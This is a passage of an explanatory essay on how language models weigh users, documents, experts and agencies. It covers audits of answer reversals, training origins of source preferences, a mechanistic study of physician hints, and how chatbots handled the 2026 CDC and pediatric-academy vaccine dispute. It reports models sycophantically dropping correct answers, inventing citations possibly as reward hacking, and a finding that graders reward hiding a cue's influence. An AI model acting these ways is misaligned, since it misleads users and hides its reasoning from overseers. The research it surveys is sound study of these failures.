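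An older experiment found deference to users who claimed no expertise. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, gave six models two passages that disagreed on one fact, one supplied by the user and the other retrieved from a database. The models were up to three times as likely to be wrong when the error was in the user's passage rather than the retrieved one. When asked which passage was more credible, five of the models chose correctly 49% to 59% of the time, close to guessing, so they had little basis besides the source for choosing between them. The models tested included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. In the newer tests described earlier, documents usually had slightly more influence than users.

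### Fixing mistakes and abandoning correct answers

A count of changed answers doesn't reveal whether the changes helped. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, designed an audit to find out. They assembled 1,989 yes-or-no questions: 890 about medical abstracts, 299 about scientific claims and 800 about contracts. Nearly all came with an excerpt that contained the evidence needed to answer. Each model answered once, and the researchers then used that answer in three separate follow-ups:

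- The prompt asked the model to reconsider.
- The prompt added that another assistant had given the opposite answer.
- The prompt added that this other assistant specialised in the field.

The dissenting assistant gave no reasons in the main audit. Its title is weak because the assistant is a specialised AI system, not a human expert.

Whether reconsidering helps depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers that the model reverses, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it reverses. On a yes-or-no question, reversing a right answer always makes it wrong and reversing a wrong one always makes it right. The change in accuracy is therefore

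change = (1 − a) × b − a × h

and it is positive only if

b ÷ h > a ÷ (1 − a)

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. When shown dissent, it reverses 5% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. It loses 45 correct answers and gains 20, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5%. The model is four times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, but at 90% accuracy it would have to be more than nine times as likely for accuracy to rise. At 70% accuracy, the same reversal rates would help, with 35 correct answers lost and 60 gained.

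By this formula, a model loses accuracy if it reverses more than (1 − a) ÷ a of its right answers, even if it corrects every mistake. At 90% initial accuracy, that limit is about 11%.

Tang and Lin ran the full audit on five models, and tested four newer ones on 250 questions with somewhat different prompts. These are the results when the specialist disagreed, with the newer models in the last four rows:

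| Model | First accuracy | Right answers reversed | Wrong answers reversed | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
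| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

All nine models were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one, but eight of them still lost accuracy. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4 reversed so many right answers that they would have lost accuracy even if they had corrected every error. Among the main five, the two small open-weight models, Llama and Mistral, lost the least accuracy. They reversed about as many answers as GPT-4o mini did, but far more of their reversals were corrections.

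Claude Opus 4.8 was the only model to meet the standard, but the evidence is very limited. It reversed seven of its 249 valid answers, correcting four wrong ones and losing three right ones, for a net gain of only one. The result does show that this model seldom deferred to a specialist who offered no argument.

Across the five main models, accuracy fell from 87% to 79% in medicine, from 86% to 77% in law, and from 86% to 83% in science.

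### How much of the damage comes from the title

Much of the loss came from disagreement itself. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 5.6% of its answers after a plain request to reconsider, 21.1% when an anonymous assistant disagreed and 23.7% when the specialist did. The title added 2.6 points and made no clear difference to accuracy. The extra reversals came from the contract questions. In medicine and science, compared with anonymous disagreement, the specialist title made the model reverse fewer answers and raised its accuracy by 3.5 points.

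The label did more harm to GPT-4o mini, raising its reversal rate by 6.9 points and lowering its accuracy by 5.2 points. Reversal rates for Llama and Mistral each rose by about 5 points. Llama's accuracy fell by 3.8 points, while Mistral's did not detectably fall. Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed fewer answers when the dissenter was a specialist, and its accuracy was 2.4 points higher. Tang and Lin suggest that the mention of a specialist might have led it to reread the excerpt, though they did not test this.

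These comparisons don't quite isolate the title's effect, because the researchers padded the prompts to similar lengths with filler such as an instruction to take a moment to consider the excerpt. A cleaner test on about 250 questions removed the padding and gave the anonymous dissenter and the specialist the same two-sentence argument. The title raised the reversal rate by 4.8 points for GPT-4o mini, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points, but only GPT-4o mini's loss was clearly distinguishable from chance.

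In September 2026 the researchers ran the same test on the four newer models. The expert's title raised the reversal rate by 1.2 to 2.4 points. No single increase was statistically significant, but the average across the four models was 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3). The title therefore still has some effect on newer models when the argument is identical, but less than it had on older ones.

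When the specialist gave an argument, Claude Opus 4.8 no longer corrected enough errors to offset the right answers it lost. It changed 5.0% of its 221 right answers and 22.2% of its 27 wrong ones, losing 11 right answers and gaining 6. It was 4.4 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but needed to be about 8.2 times as likely to break even. The prompt left out the model's first answer, which came from a separate run in July, so this is not quite a test of revision. The older models did far worse. GPT-4o mini corrected 70% of its errors when a specialist argued against it, but its accuracy fell from 91.8% to 72.1% because it also gave up more than a quarter of its right answers.

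### A prestigious source with weak or strong evidence

Agencies and professors usually cite studies, so a model has to weigh their standing against the quality of the evidence. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied both. They asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale of agreement, and had each model write a claim that contradicted its own view. They then attributed this claim to the World Health Organization (WHO), a professor of epidemiology at Johns Hopkins, a dietitian or an anonymous Reddit user. The evidence ranged from a pilot study of 24 people with no control group to a randomised trial of 8,200.

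Qi and Lerman measured how easily a model gave way by dividing its movement towards the counter-claim by the authority level times the evidence level, each numbered from 1 to 4. Four of the claims were plainly false, such as one that 5G signals sever the bonds in human DNA. Average scores on these were between 0.02 and 0.26, and the researchers conclude that the models were immune. But dividing this way makes movement look small when the sources are strong. A two-point shift towards a false claim from the WHO, backed by the randomised trial, scores 2 ÷ 16, or 0.125.

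The unadjusted figures in the paper's appendix are less reassuring. The WHO's name moved all four models one to two points towards the false claims on average, and higher-ranking sources moved them further. No combination of source and evidence moved Qwen3.5 9B on 5G or on vaccines and autism, so its shift must have come mostly from a claim about genetically modified food. The WHO has never made any of these claims, so a model could have treated the attribution as false instead of revising its answer on the science.

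Qi and Lerman found no consistent backfire effect, in which a prestigious source makes a model hold its original view more firmly. They averaged the results for each pairing of a model and a claim, and only 5 of the 48 averages were negative, all of them small. Their appendix describes a backfire that grows with authority on claims in absolute language, such as one that walking more than 7,500 steps a day has no added benefit. But the models mostly agreed with these claims at first and agreed less after the WHO objected, which is persuasion by the paper's definition. The danger in this experiment was that models believed a falsehood when a respected name was attached to it.

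A higher rank also did not always add to the effect of weak evidence. Grok 3 yielded on a claim about the ketogenic diet when a Reddit user cited the pilot study. When the evidence was weak, the professor and the WHO never moved it further than the Reddit user or the dietitian did.

### When following an expert is reasonable

An expert's title is useful evidence about who is likely to be right, as Tang and Lin accept. They say that whether a given shift in an answer is warranted depends on how reliable such experts are on the task, which their audit could not establish. The specialist in their audit always disagreed with the model, whether the model was right or wrong, so the disagreement was not evidence of a mistake.

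A real expert disagrees with the model more often when the model is wrong. The next table assumes a model that correctly answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and an expert whose errors are independent of the model's. The break-even rule still holds, but *a* must now be the model's accuracy on the disputed questions alone.

| Expert | Disputed questions the model has right | Disputed questions the model has wrong | Ratio needed to gain accuracy |
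|---|---|---|---|
| Always disagrees, as in the audit | 900 | 100 | 9 |
| Right 70% of the time | 270 | 70 | 3.9 |
| Right 90% of the time | 90 | 90 | 1 |
| Right 95% of the time | 45 | 95 | 0.5 |

A model that always deferred to the best of these experts would correct 95 wrong answers and lose 45 right ones, raising its accuracy from 90% to 95%. The audit measured losses when the dissent carried no information and the model had the evidence in front of it, so those losses don't predict what happens when a model listens to a good doctor.

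The same reservation applies to the unanimous groups. Bajaj and Tiganj made their experts right only half the time, and the models had no way of knowing this. Outside the experiment, if nine independent experts were each right 70% of the time, their agreement would multiply the odds that their answer was correct by about 2,000, so a model that refused to follow them would usually be making a mistake.

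DeepSeek-R1 gained 38.1 points when the board-certified physician was right and lost 35.6 when the physician was wrong, so on average it would benefit from any physician who was right more than 48% of the time (35.6 ÷ 73.7). This assumes that the physician's mistakes are no more common on the questions where the model is easiest to mislead. Most doctors would probably be right more often than that on medical exam questions.

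Deferring to an expert is useful only if the model does it on the right questions. If an expert is right 80% of the time and makes independent errors, a model should follow the expert where it is 60% sure of its own answer and keep its answer where it is 99% sure. To do this, it needs a fair estimate of its own chance of being right. The models in the audit had some of this ability. The five main ones reversed about 30% of their answers on questions where a small screening model had given mixed answers, and 16% where it had been consistent. But even on the questions with consistent screening answers, 71% of the reversals turned a right answer into a wrong one.

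Models also respond to what a prompt says about the expert's reliability. In a separate test by Tang and Lin, Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 7.8% of its answers for a specialist, 8.8% for one with a record of correct answers on similar questions, and only 1.4% for one who "may be wrong". The other four models tested followed the same order. A track record is a good reason to give an expert more weight. The effect of the warning is harder to interpret. Any expert may be wrong, so a model that drops most of its deference after this warning may be responding to the tone of the description.

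A model that ignored experts altogether would score well on a test that only counts how often models accept false claims. Kumar and Chopra recommend also measuring how well a model uses correct information from a source. This second measure matters most when the expert knows something the model doesn't. The audit's excerpts gave the models nearly everything they needed, so a contrary answer without reasons added little. But a doctor who has examined the patient may have good evidence for an answer that the model doesn't have access to.

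## How models learn whom to trust

The models in the earlier experiments ranked government agencies above newspapers and newspapers above private individuals without being told to. They must have learned this ranking in training, either from the pretraining text, in which people constantly cite, praise and doubt sources, or from post-training, which rewards some kinds of answer over others. Which stage it came from matters in practice because a developer can revise post-training far more cheaply than pretraining.

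### Evidence for pretraining

Khan and colleagues suggest that models with strong preferences, even those built by different companies, rank news outlets similarly because their training data includes much of the same web text. The researchers also suggest that larger models have stronger preferences because they can learn more of what that text implies about each outlet.

Both arguments are indirect. Developers share post-training methods too, and some train their models on the output of other companies' models, so similar rankings could also arise after pretraining.

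Khan and colleagues tested a simple version of the pretraining account, in which a model favours outlets whose names often appear near words of approval. They counted the documents in ten large collections of training text that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks. This rules out only a crude form of learning, because the counts included accusations that an outlet had betrayed journalistic standards as well as praise. The collections were also stand-ins for the models' actual training data, which the developers have not published.

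Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, may have found a more specific trace of pretraining text. They showed people and 11 models pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence in each pair should have a citation. People chose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked "citation needed" 58.7% of the time, compared with 68.6% for GPT-5 and 74.8% for Llama 70B. Ando and Harada conclude that the models had absorbed the editors' habits. The editors and the models may instead both have been better than the people in the study at spotting doubtful claims. The test also covers only which claims need a source, not which sources deserve trust.

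The best controlled evidence comes from a study of other biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, separately on two sets of instruction data, the sample tasks and answers that teach a model to follow requests. They trained each model on each set three times with different random seeds, which gave 12 models. They scored every model on 32 cognitive biases, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

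Models with the same pretrained base had more similar bias scores than models trained on the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from the instruction data. On a measure of grouping that runs from −1 to 1, sorting the models by base gave 0.104, compared with 0.028 for sorting by instruction data and 0.014 for sorting at random. Even 0.104 indicates loose groups, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

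Before instruction training, the OLMo and T5 base models both scored near zero on one test of belief bias (0.04 and −0.03, respectively). After their original instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most of the models were still biased in the direction associated with their base model. Instruction training therefore brought out a bias whose direction depended largely on the base model.

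Source preferences might develop in the same way, but Itzhak and colleagues did not measure them. They also did not use preference training, in which a model learns from ratings of its answers. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size, so some of the effects the researchers attribute to pretraining may come from those differences rather than from the training text.

### What post-training changes

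Two models built on Llama 3.1 8B provide the clearest evidence that post-training matters. Meta trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek trained the other on reasoning written by its R1 model. Khan and colleagues calculated the percentage of comparisons each source won when the content was held fixed, then took the standard deviation of those percentages, which would be zero for a model with no preferences.

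| Sources compared | Meta's version | DeepSeek's version |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets of different political leanings | 19.0 | 4.1 |
| News outlets from different parts of the world | 14.6 | 0.6 |
| Journals and conferences | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| Online shops | 1.4 | 0.0 |

DeepSeek's version had much weaker preferences among news outlets but somewhat stronger ones among journals and conferences, so its training did not simply make it indifferent to sources. This result is compatible with the finding that pretraining shapes most cognitive biases, although Khan and colleagues contrast the two. A model could learn associations with each source's name in pretraining, and post-training could then determine how much those associations affect its answers.

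Post-training also affects how models weigh users' claims against documents' claims. As described earlier, the Llama models favoured users before post-training and documents after it. Li and colleagues found a smaller shift in the Qwen3 family, where the user's influence fell from 0.95 to 0.84 times the document's. They suggest that post-training may reward reliance on authoritative sources. On school mathematics, however, Qwen3 8B moved the other way, with the ratio rising from 0.76 to 0.97 without reasoning and 0.99 with it. A pretrained model has also had little training on conversations with a "user", so part of the change may come from learning what that label means.

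Training models on human choices can change related behavior, but not reliably. Ando and Harada trained five models on people's choices of which sentence to cite. Agreement with people rose by 9% to 12% in three of the models and fell slightly in the other two, Llama 70B and Mistral Small.

### What raters and reward models favour

In a common form of post-training, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters prefer answers that cite official bodies, the language model could learn to favour those bodies.

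Training on ordinary users' votes would be unlikely to teach a model to rank social media users last, as most models did in the test with invented sources. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers from two chatbots that could search the web. Users tended to choose answers that cited technology sites, community platforms such as Substack, or social media, and to reject those that cited Wikipedia. These associations were small, and a user asking for a product recommendation may have good reason to prefer a forum to an encyclopedia.

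The number of citations mattered more than their type. Citations unrelated to the claim helped an answer win votes almost as much as ones that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). A model trained on these votes could learn to make its answers look well sourced without learning which sources to believe.

Experts were less impressed by additional citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of scientific answers made by 102 researchers. The researchers were 3.5 points less likely to prefer an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival, but 1.8 points more likely to prefer one that drew on a wider variety of sources. For Skywork, a model trained to judge answers, the corresponding differences were larger, at −12.8 and +7.0 points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, people penalised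 answers whose citations did not match their reference lists, but none of the four model judges tested penalised them as strongly.

Those judges could not open the cited sources. When Hou and colleagues altered the publication dates in the reference lists, all four judges marked an answer down more for wrong past years than for future years. Their scores evidently depended on how a reference looked, but not in a way that reflected whether it could exist. All of these results are correlations except those for the altered references.

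A reward that counts sources without checking them could encourage a model to invent them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open-weight models at successive stages of training on 900 questions in law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate in post-trained models, but lowered it in three pretrained models and raised it in a fourth. A simple evaluator that looked only at surface features chose the post-trained answers 86% of the time, mostly because they cited more. Naboulsi concludes that rewards possibly caused the fabrication, but that this is not proven, because a model that merely obeys a request for citations would behave similarly. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

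Developers can reward models for citing passages that support their claims. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes training models for long research tasks, with another model grading whether the cited passages support each claim fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). This score does not depend on who published a passage, so citing a blog earns the same credit as citing a health agency for the same supporting text.

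Rewards may also affect whether a model admits that it deferred. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used GPT-4o in place of a reward model to score, one at a time, answers that had changed to follow a cue in the prompt. GPT-4o favoured answers that did not admit the cue's influence, at rates of 63% to 71% depending on the model that wrote them. Training on such scores could teach a model to hide its deference without making it defer less often.

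### Following a wrong hint through the layers

Researchers can also look inside a trained model to see where a source label takes effect. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, using three small models and a set of medical exam questions. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy.) After each question, they added a line saying that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was, for example, B. The four ranks ran from first-year medical student to board-certified physician, as in the earlier study by Mammen and colleagues. For each question, the suggested answer was the same wrong letter at every rank. The model had to reply with only a letter.

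The physician's hints lowered accuracy the most, and the effect weakened with each lower rank. The size of the effect is uncertain because Joswin and colleagues describe the starting accuracy in two ways. They write that they used only questions each model had answered correctly without a hint, which would make it 100%. They also give it as roughly 60%, which would fit the full set of questions. The last two columns below show the effect each description would imply. The 60% case assumes that no wrong answer became right.

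| Model | Accuracy with the physician's wrong hint | Right answers lost, if accuracy started at 100% | Right answers lost, if it started at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 85% | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 71% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34% | 66% | 43% |

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a long list of numbers, called activations, and the model computes its next word from the final list. Joswin and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which applies that same computation to the activations at every layer. This showed which answer letter the model would have given if it had stopped there. They then looked for the layer from which the physician's letter stayed at least five percentage points ahead of the correct one.

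The takeover came at layer 17 of 32 in Llama, 28 of 42 in Gemma and 29 of 36 in Qwen, so it was late in Qwen but only about halfway through Llama. Up to that layer, the hints made no visible difference. But the speaker's title may already have had an effect by then, because the logit lens detects only a leaning towards one letter or another. A model could have encoded that the speaker was a physician before that information changed its answer.

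To test whether the activations at this layer cause the change, the researchers ran each question with and without the physician's hint and subtracted the activations without the hint from those with it. They then added this difference vector to the activations from the run without the hint. In 63% to 82% of the cases where the physician's hint had changed the model's answer, the model now gave the physician's answer even with no hint in its prompt.

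Adding (hinted − unhinted) to the unhinted activations produces the hinted ones, so the researchers had in effect copied the model's state from the hinted run into the unhinted run, but only at the last position in the text. The result shows that most of the hint's influence had reached that position by that layer.

When Joswin and colleagues averaged the vectors over all questions and added the average instead, it changed at most 7% of answers, no more than a random vector did. They conclude that the models have no general "trust more" signal that a developer could subtract. But each question's vector also contains a push towards a particular letter, and averaging pushes towards A, B, C and D would largely cancel them. They partly addressed this by subtracting the first-year student's activations from the physician's, since both had named the same letter. The average of those differences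 also had almost no effect. But by this layer the physician has already pushed the model further towards the letter than the student has, so the differences still contain pushes that could cancel when averaged. Averaging at an earlier layer, or separately for each letter, would be a better test.

### Erased or overridden?

Joswin and colleagues argue that the physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, to identify the correct letter in runs without hints, then applied them to runs with hints. The probes still worked when the model did not follow the physician's hint, but when it did, the accuracy of Gemma's probes fell from over 90% to about 5%.

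An accuracy of 5% is too low to be explained by erasure. With four options, a probe that found no information about the answer should be right about 25% of the time by guessing. Joswin and colleagues say the probe is reading the hinted letter instead. In the runs without hints, the model had answered these questions correctly, so the correct letter was also the one it was about to give. The probes may have learned to detect the model's coming answer rather than the correct one, in which case they would fail whenever the model switched answers.

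The researchers used both a simple and a more flexible type of probe, and argue that because both failed, the correct answer could not have survived in another form. But neither type was trained on hinted runs, so neither could have been fitted to that other form. Training new probes on hinted runs would be a more direct test. If the new probes recovered the correct letter, the answer was still there, but if they failed, it might be gone or stored in a form they could not decode.

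One of the paper's own examples is another reason to describe the models' knowledge as "overridden" rather than "erased". Asked to reason aloud about a diabetic patient, Gemma correctly worked out that the urine would have low pH and low bicarbonate, with or without the hint. With the hint, it then chose an option that listed high bicarbonate, so it still had the knowledge but did not use it to choose the answer. In another example, Qwen attributed a baby's caramel-like smell to the wrong disease to make the physician's answer fit, which is closer to corrupted knowledge. Joswin and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations and do not report how common each kind of failure is.

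The layer-by-layer results may not carry over to frontier models, which usually reason at length before answering. Each word of that reasoning passes through all the layers and becomes input for the next word, so the model can identify a conflict between a hint and the evidence, or generate arguments for the hint, over many steps. The layer where the final letter changes would then show only the last step. Reasoning does not necessarily make a model less sensitive to source labels. Li and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models favoured documents over users slightly more when they reasoned first.

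Titles may also matter more than descriptions of skill. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2026) found that a speaker's level of expertise changed models' rate of agreement by no more than 4.4%. According to Joswin and colleagues, that study had speakers describe their own expertise, often in an unrelated subject, with phrases such as "able to work independently on common tasks". If titles explain the difference, that would be consistent with models learning from text in which a physician's word settles medical questions. But the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

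Joswin and colleagues believe the models learned the medical hierarchy in training, but all three had been through both pretraining and post-training, so the experiment cannot show at which stage the models learned it. The developers also publish versions that have only been pretrained. Giving those versions the same hints would show whether they favor a physician's hints over a student's even without post-training.

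## Medicine: when health agencies, medical societies and clinicians disagree

Each exam question in the experiments above had one right answer, and the only authority in the prompt was a physician's title. In practice, official medical bodies sometimes contradict one another. The sharpest recent case is the public disagreement about vaccines between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the American Academy of Pediatrics, the country's main professional society for children's doctors.

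### Vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, the CDC stated on its autism and vaccines page that studies had shown no link between the two. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements*, the new version began with the statement that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, because studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, said that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

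The academy, the Autism Science Foundation and other groups rejected the change. In CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, Susan Kressly, the academy's president at the time, cites more than 40 high-quality studies from seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people. The theory of a link goes back to a fraudulent 1998 paper on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The journal that published the paper retracted it.

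The evidence supports the academy. HHS objects that the studies have not definitively ruled out an association, but no study can prove that an effect is exactly zero. It can only limit how large the effect could be. Suppose researchers compare 500,000 vaccinated children with 500,000 unvaccinated ones and find autism in 200 of every 10,000 children in both groups. The margin of error on the difference is

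1.96 × √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 500,000) = 0.00055

or about 5.5 children in 10,000. The study could not exclude a rise from 200 to 205, but it would be strong evidence against a rise to 220. This margin covers only chance. Families who refuse vaccines may differ from other families in ways that affect diagnosis, which is why it helps that researchers in several countries reached the same result. By HHS's standard, nobody could ever say that anything doesn't cause autism.

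The way the page changed also affects how much weight the CDC's name should carry. CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees at HHS devised the new text without input from the agency's relevant experts, who had reviewed earlier changes. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., later said he had ordered the change. The CDC earned its reputation through a review process that this page did not go through, so a model should give the page less weight than it usually gives the agency.

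The page also contradicted itself. The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed near the top with an asterisk, and a note at the bottom said it was kept under an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. Retrieval software often splits a web page into short passages and gives the model only a few of them, so a model could receive the heading without the sentence that disputes it, or the reverse. Either passage would be correctly labelled as coming from the CDC.

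### Which vaccine schedule is in force

The dispute soon spread to the childhood schedule, which lists the vaccines every child should have and when. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*, an HHS assessment had compared the US schedule with those of other rich countries and raised concerns about safety and falling public trust. The academy opposed the cuts and kept publishing its own schedule. Its parents' guide, *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026), describes that schedule as based on continuing review of the latest data.

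The academy and other medical groups also sued. On 16 March, federal judge Brian Murphy blocked the January cuts, which returned the federal schedule to its May 2025 version. He also set aside votes by the CDC's vaccine advisory panel and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving on it. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the government appealed only the part of the ruling about the appointees. As of 6 October, when the appeals court heard the case, it had not yet decided, and the advisory panel had not met since Murphy's ruling.

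The president meanwhile issued his own recommendations in an executive order of 10 August. *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026) recommends vaccines against 11 diseases for all children. It also calls for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots once they are available in the country. Public health experts cited in *Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids* (Stein, 2026) said that could take years. In *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), the health policy organisation KFF expected little immediate effect, noting that courts had blocked similar moves and that states were increasingly separating their policies from federal advice.

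| Federal document | Routine recommendations for all children | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC schedule, May 2025 | 17 vaccines | In force, because the court suspended its replacement |
| CDC schedule, January 2026 | 11 vaccines | Suspended since 16 March |
| Executive order, August 2026 | Vaccines against 11 diseases | Federal policy, but it does not itself replace the CDC schedule |

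A model that follows the newest federal document will therefore get the schedule wrong. For example, Kennedy's panel voted to weaken the recommendation that all newborns get the hepatitis B vaccine, but Murphy set that vote aside, so the older recommendation stands. The August order, however, lists the vaccine only for high-risk groups and for families who choose it with their doctor. A chatbot that retrieves this genuine, recent presidential order could tell a parent that the government no longer recommends the shot for every baby.

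A better answer would say that the CDC schedule in force and the academy both recommend the shot for newborns, and that the White House wants to change this. If the parent asks which vaccines a school requires, the answer depends on state law rather than on either body. When HHS announced the January schedule, it promised that insurers would still cover every vaccine the CDC then recommended, at no cost to the family.

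All of this changes quickly. *The unharmonious 2026 child and adolescent immunization schedule* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026) needed an update because of five developments after its submission, including changes to the advisory panel's charter. A model that relies on stored knowledge will often describe an earlier stage of the dispute.

### How clinicians chose

By the middle of 2026, many paediatricians no longer sent families to the CDC for vaccine advice. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, interviewed John Snyder, a paediatrician in Massachusetts who had relied on the agency for 30 years. He used to read its weekly outbreak reports, check its travel advice and direct worried parents to its website. He now calls the CDC "a completely unreputable source of information". Some doctors and health departments have begun writing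 their own guidance.

Others have adopted the academy's schedule. The Public Health Communications Collaborative's *What to Know About Changes to Federal Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) advises people who communicate with the public to treat it as the most current and accurate. It notes that the academy has 67,000 members and has made vaccine recommendations for over 90 years. ContagionLive (2026) reported that the National Foundation for Infectious Diseases repeated its endorsement of the academy's schedule after the August order.

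Interviews and endorsements show the direction of the shift but not how many clinicians have made it. The endorsements are also not independent evidence about vaccines, because the bodies that issued them have read the same studies. They are better evidence about the CDC, because Snyder and the organisations knew the agency's earlier work well and lowered their opinion of the agency after watching its process change. This is a sound use of a track record, but a model can do the same only if its training text or search results describe the change.

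But Snyder's verdict is broader than the evidence warrants. Political appointees rewrote a page on autism, but that is weak evidence about whether the CDC still counts measles cases correctly. A model that distrusted the agency on every subject would lose a lot of sound information, most of it written before the dispute.

### What chatbots have answered

A general preference for government agencies would favour the CDC's new page on vaccines and autism, but it is not enough to predict what a model will tell a parent. That preference appeared in tests with invented facts, whereas models have learned about this topic from decades of text that rejects a link.

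Direct tests since the split are few and informal. On 14 October, Ross (2026) reported in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* that the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics had asked ChatGPT questions such as "Should I vaccinate my kid against the measles?" and "Can the vaccine cause autism?" Pennsylvania had by then recorded more than 1,000 measles cases, the most of any state.

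ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination. It cited the CDC for the timing of the two doses, the first at 12 to 15 months and the second at 4 to 6 years, and said they were 97% effective. But it also said the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism, which contradicts the CDC's November 2025 text on the subject.

This is the right pattern, but the test doesn't show what produced it. ChatGPT may have judged the studies, followed the academy and other medical bodies, or repeated what the CDC used to say. None of the questions Ross lists mentions the disagreement between the CDC and the academy. Measles is also an easy case, since even the August order recommends that vaccine for all children. A question about hepatitis B at birth, with the order and the academy's schedule both in the prompt, would be much harder.

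The researchers also pressed ChatGPT to help them refuse vaccines. When they asked what a parent could tell a doctor to support refusing, it suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to prepare questions. It did find a practice in Philadelphia that accepts unvaccinated children. When they asked for key papers on the vaccine's risks, it promised to separate papers on real adverse effects from those that later work had contradicted, but then listed none. Ross counts this as resistance to a loaded request. It was also a missed opportunity to share evidence of the vaccine's known side effects, such as fever and, rarely, the seizures it can cause. A parent who asks for evidence and gets none may conclude that the chatbot is hiding it.

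KFF had earlier tracked which agencies chatbots name. In *AI Chatbots as Health Information Sources* (Washington and Yilma), Hagere Yilma describes asking ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot about 11 false claims in November 2023, March 2024 and August 2024. The claims came from a KFF poll and covered firearms and health law as well as medicine. At first, ChatGPT named specific agencies such as the CDC only for questions on COVID-19 or vaccines, and otherwise told users to consult trusted sources. By 2024 it named institutions on more subjects. Gemini went from naming institutions on most questions to giving general links on some. Copilot cited public health organisations throughout, along with news articles, research and fact-checking sites.

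These observations come from one user and end more than a year before the CDC changed its page. They show that chatbots were already naming agencies as a sign of reliability when the agencies and medical societies still mostly agreed, and that this varied by product and month. An agency's name in an answer is poor evidence that the agency's advice determined the answer. ChatGPT could have learned the two-dose schedule from thousands of pages and added the CDC's name afterwards.

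### Disagreements of fact

The disagreement about autism is factual, so evidence can settle it. A good answer to such a question states what the evidence supports, says which body disagrees, and explains what is wrong with that body's argument. Leaving out the CDC would be a mistake, because a parent may have read its page and need to know why the chatbot contradicts it, but presenting the two sides as equal would be worse.

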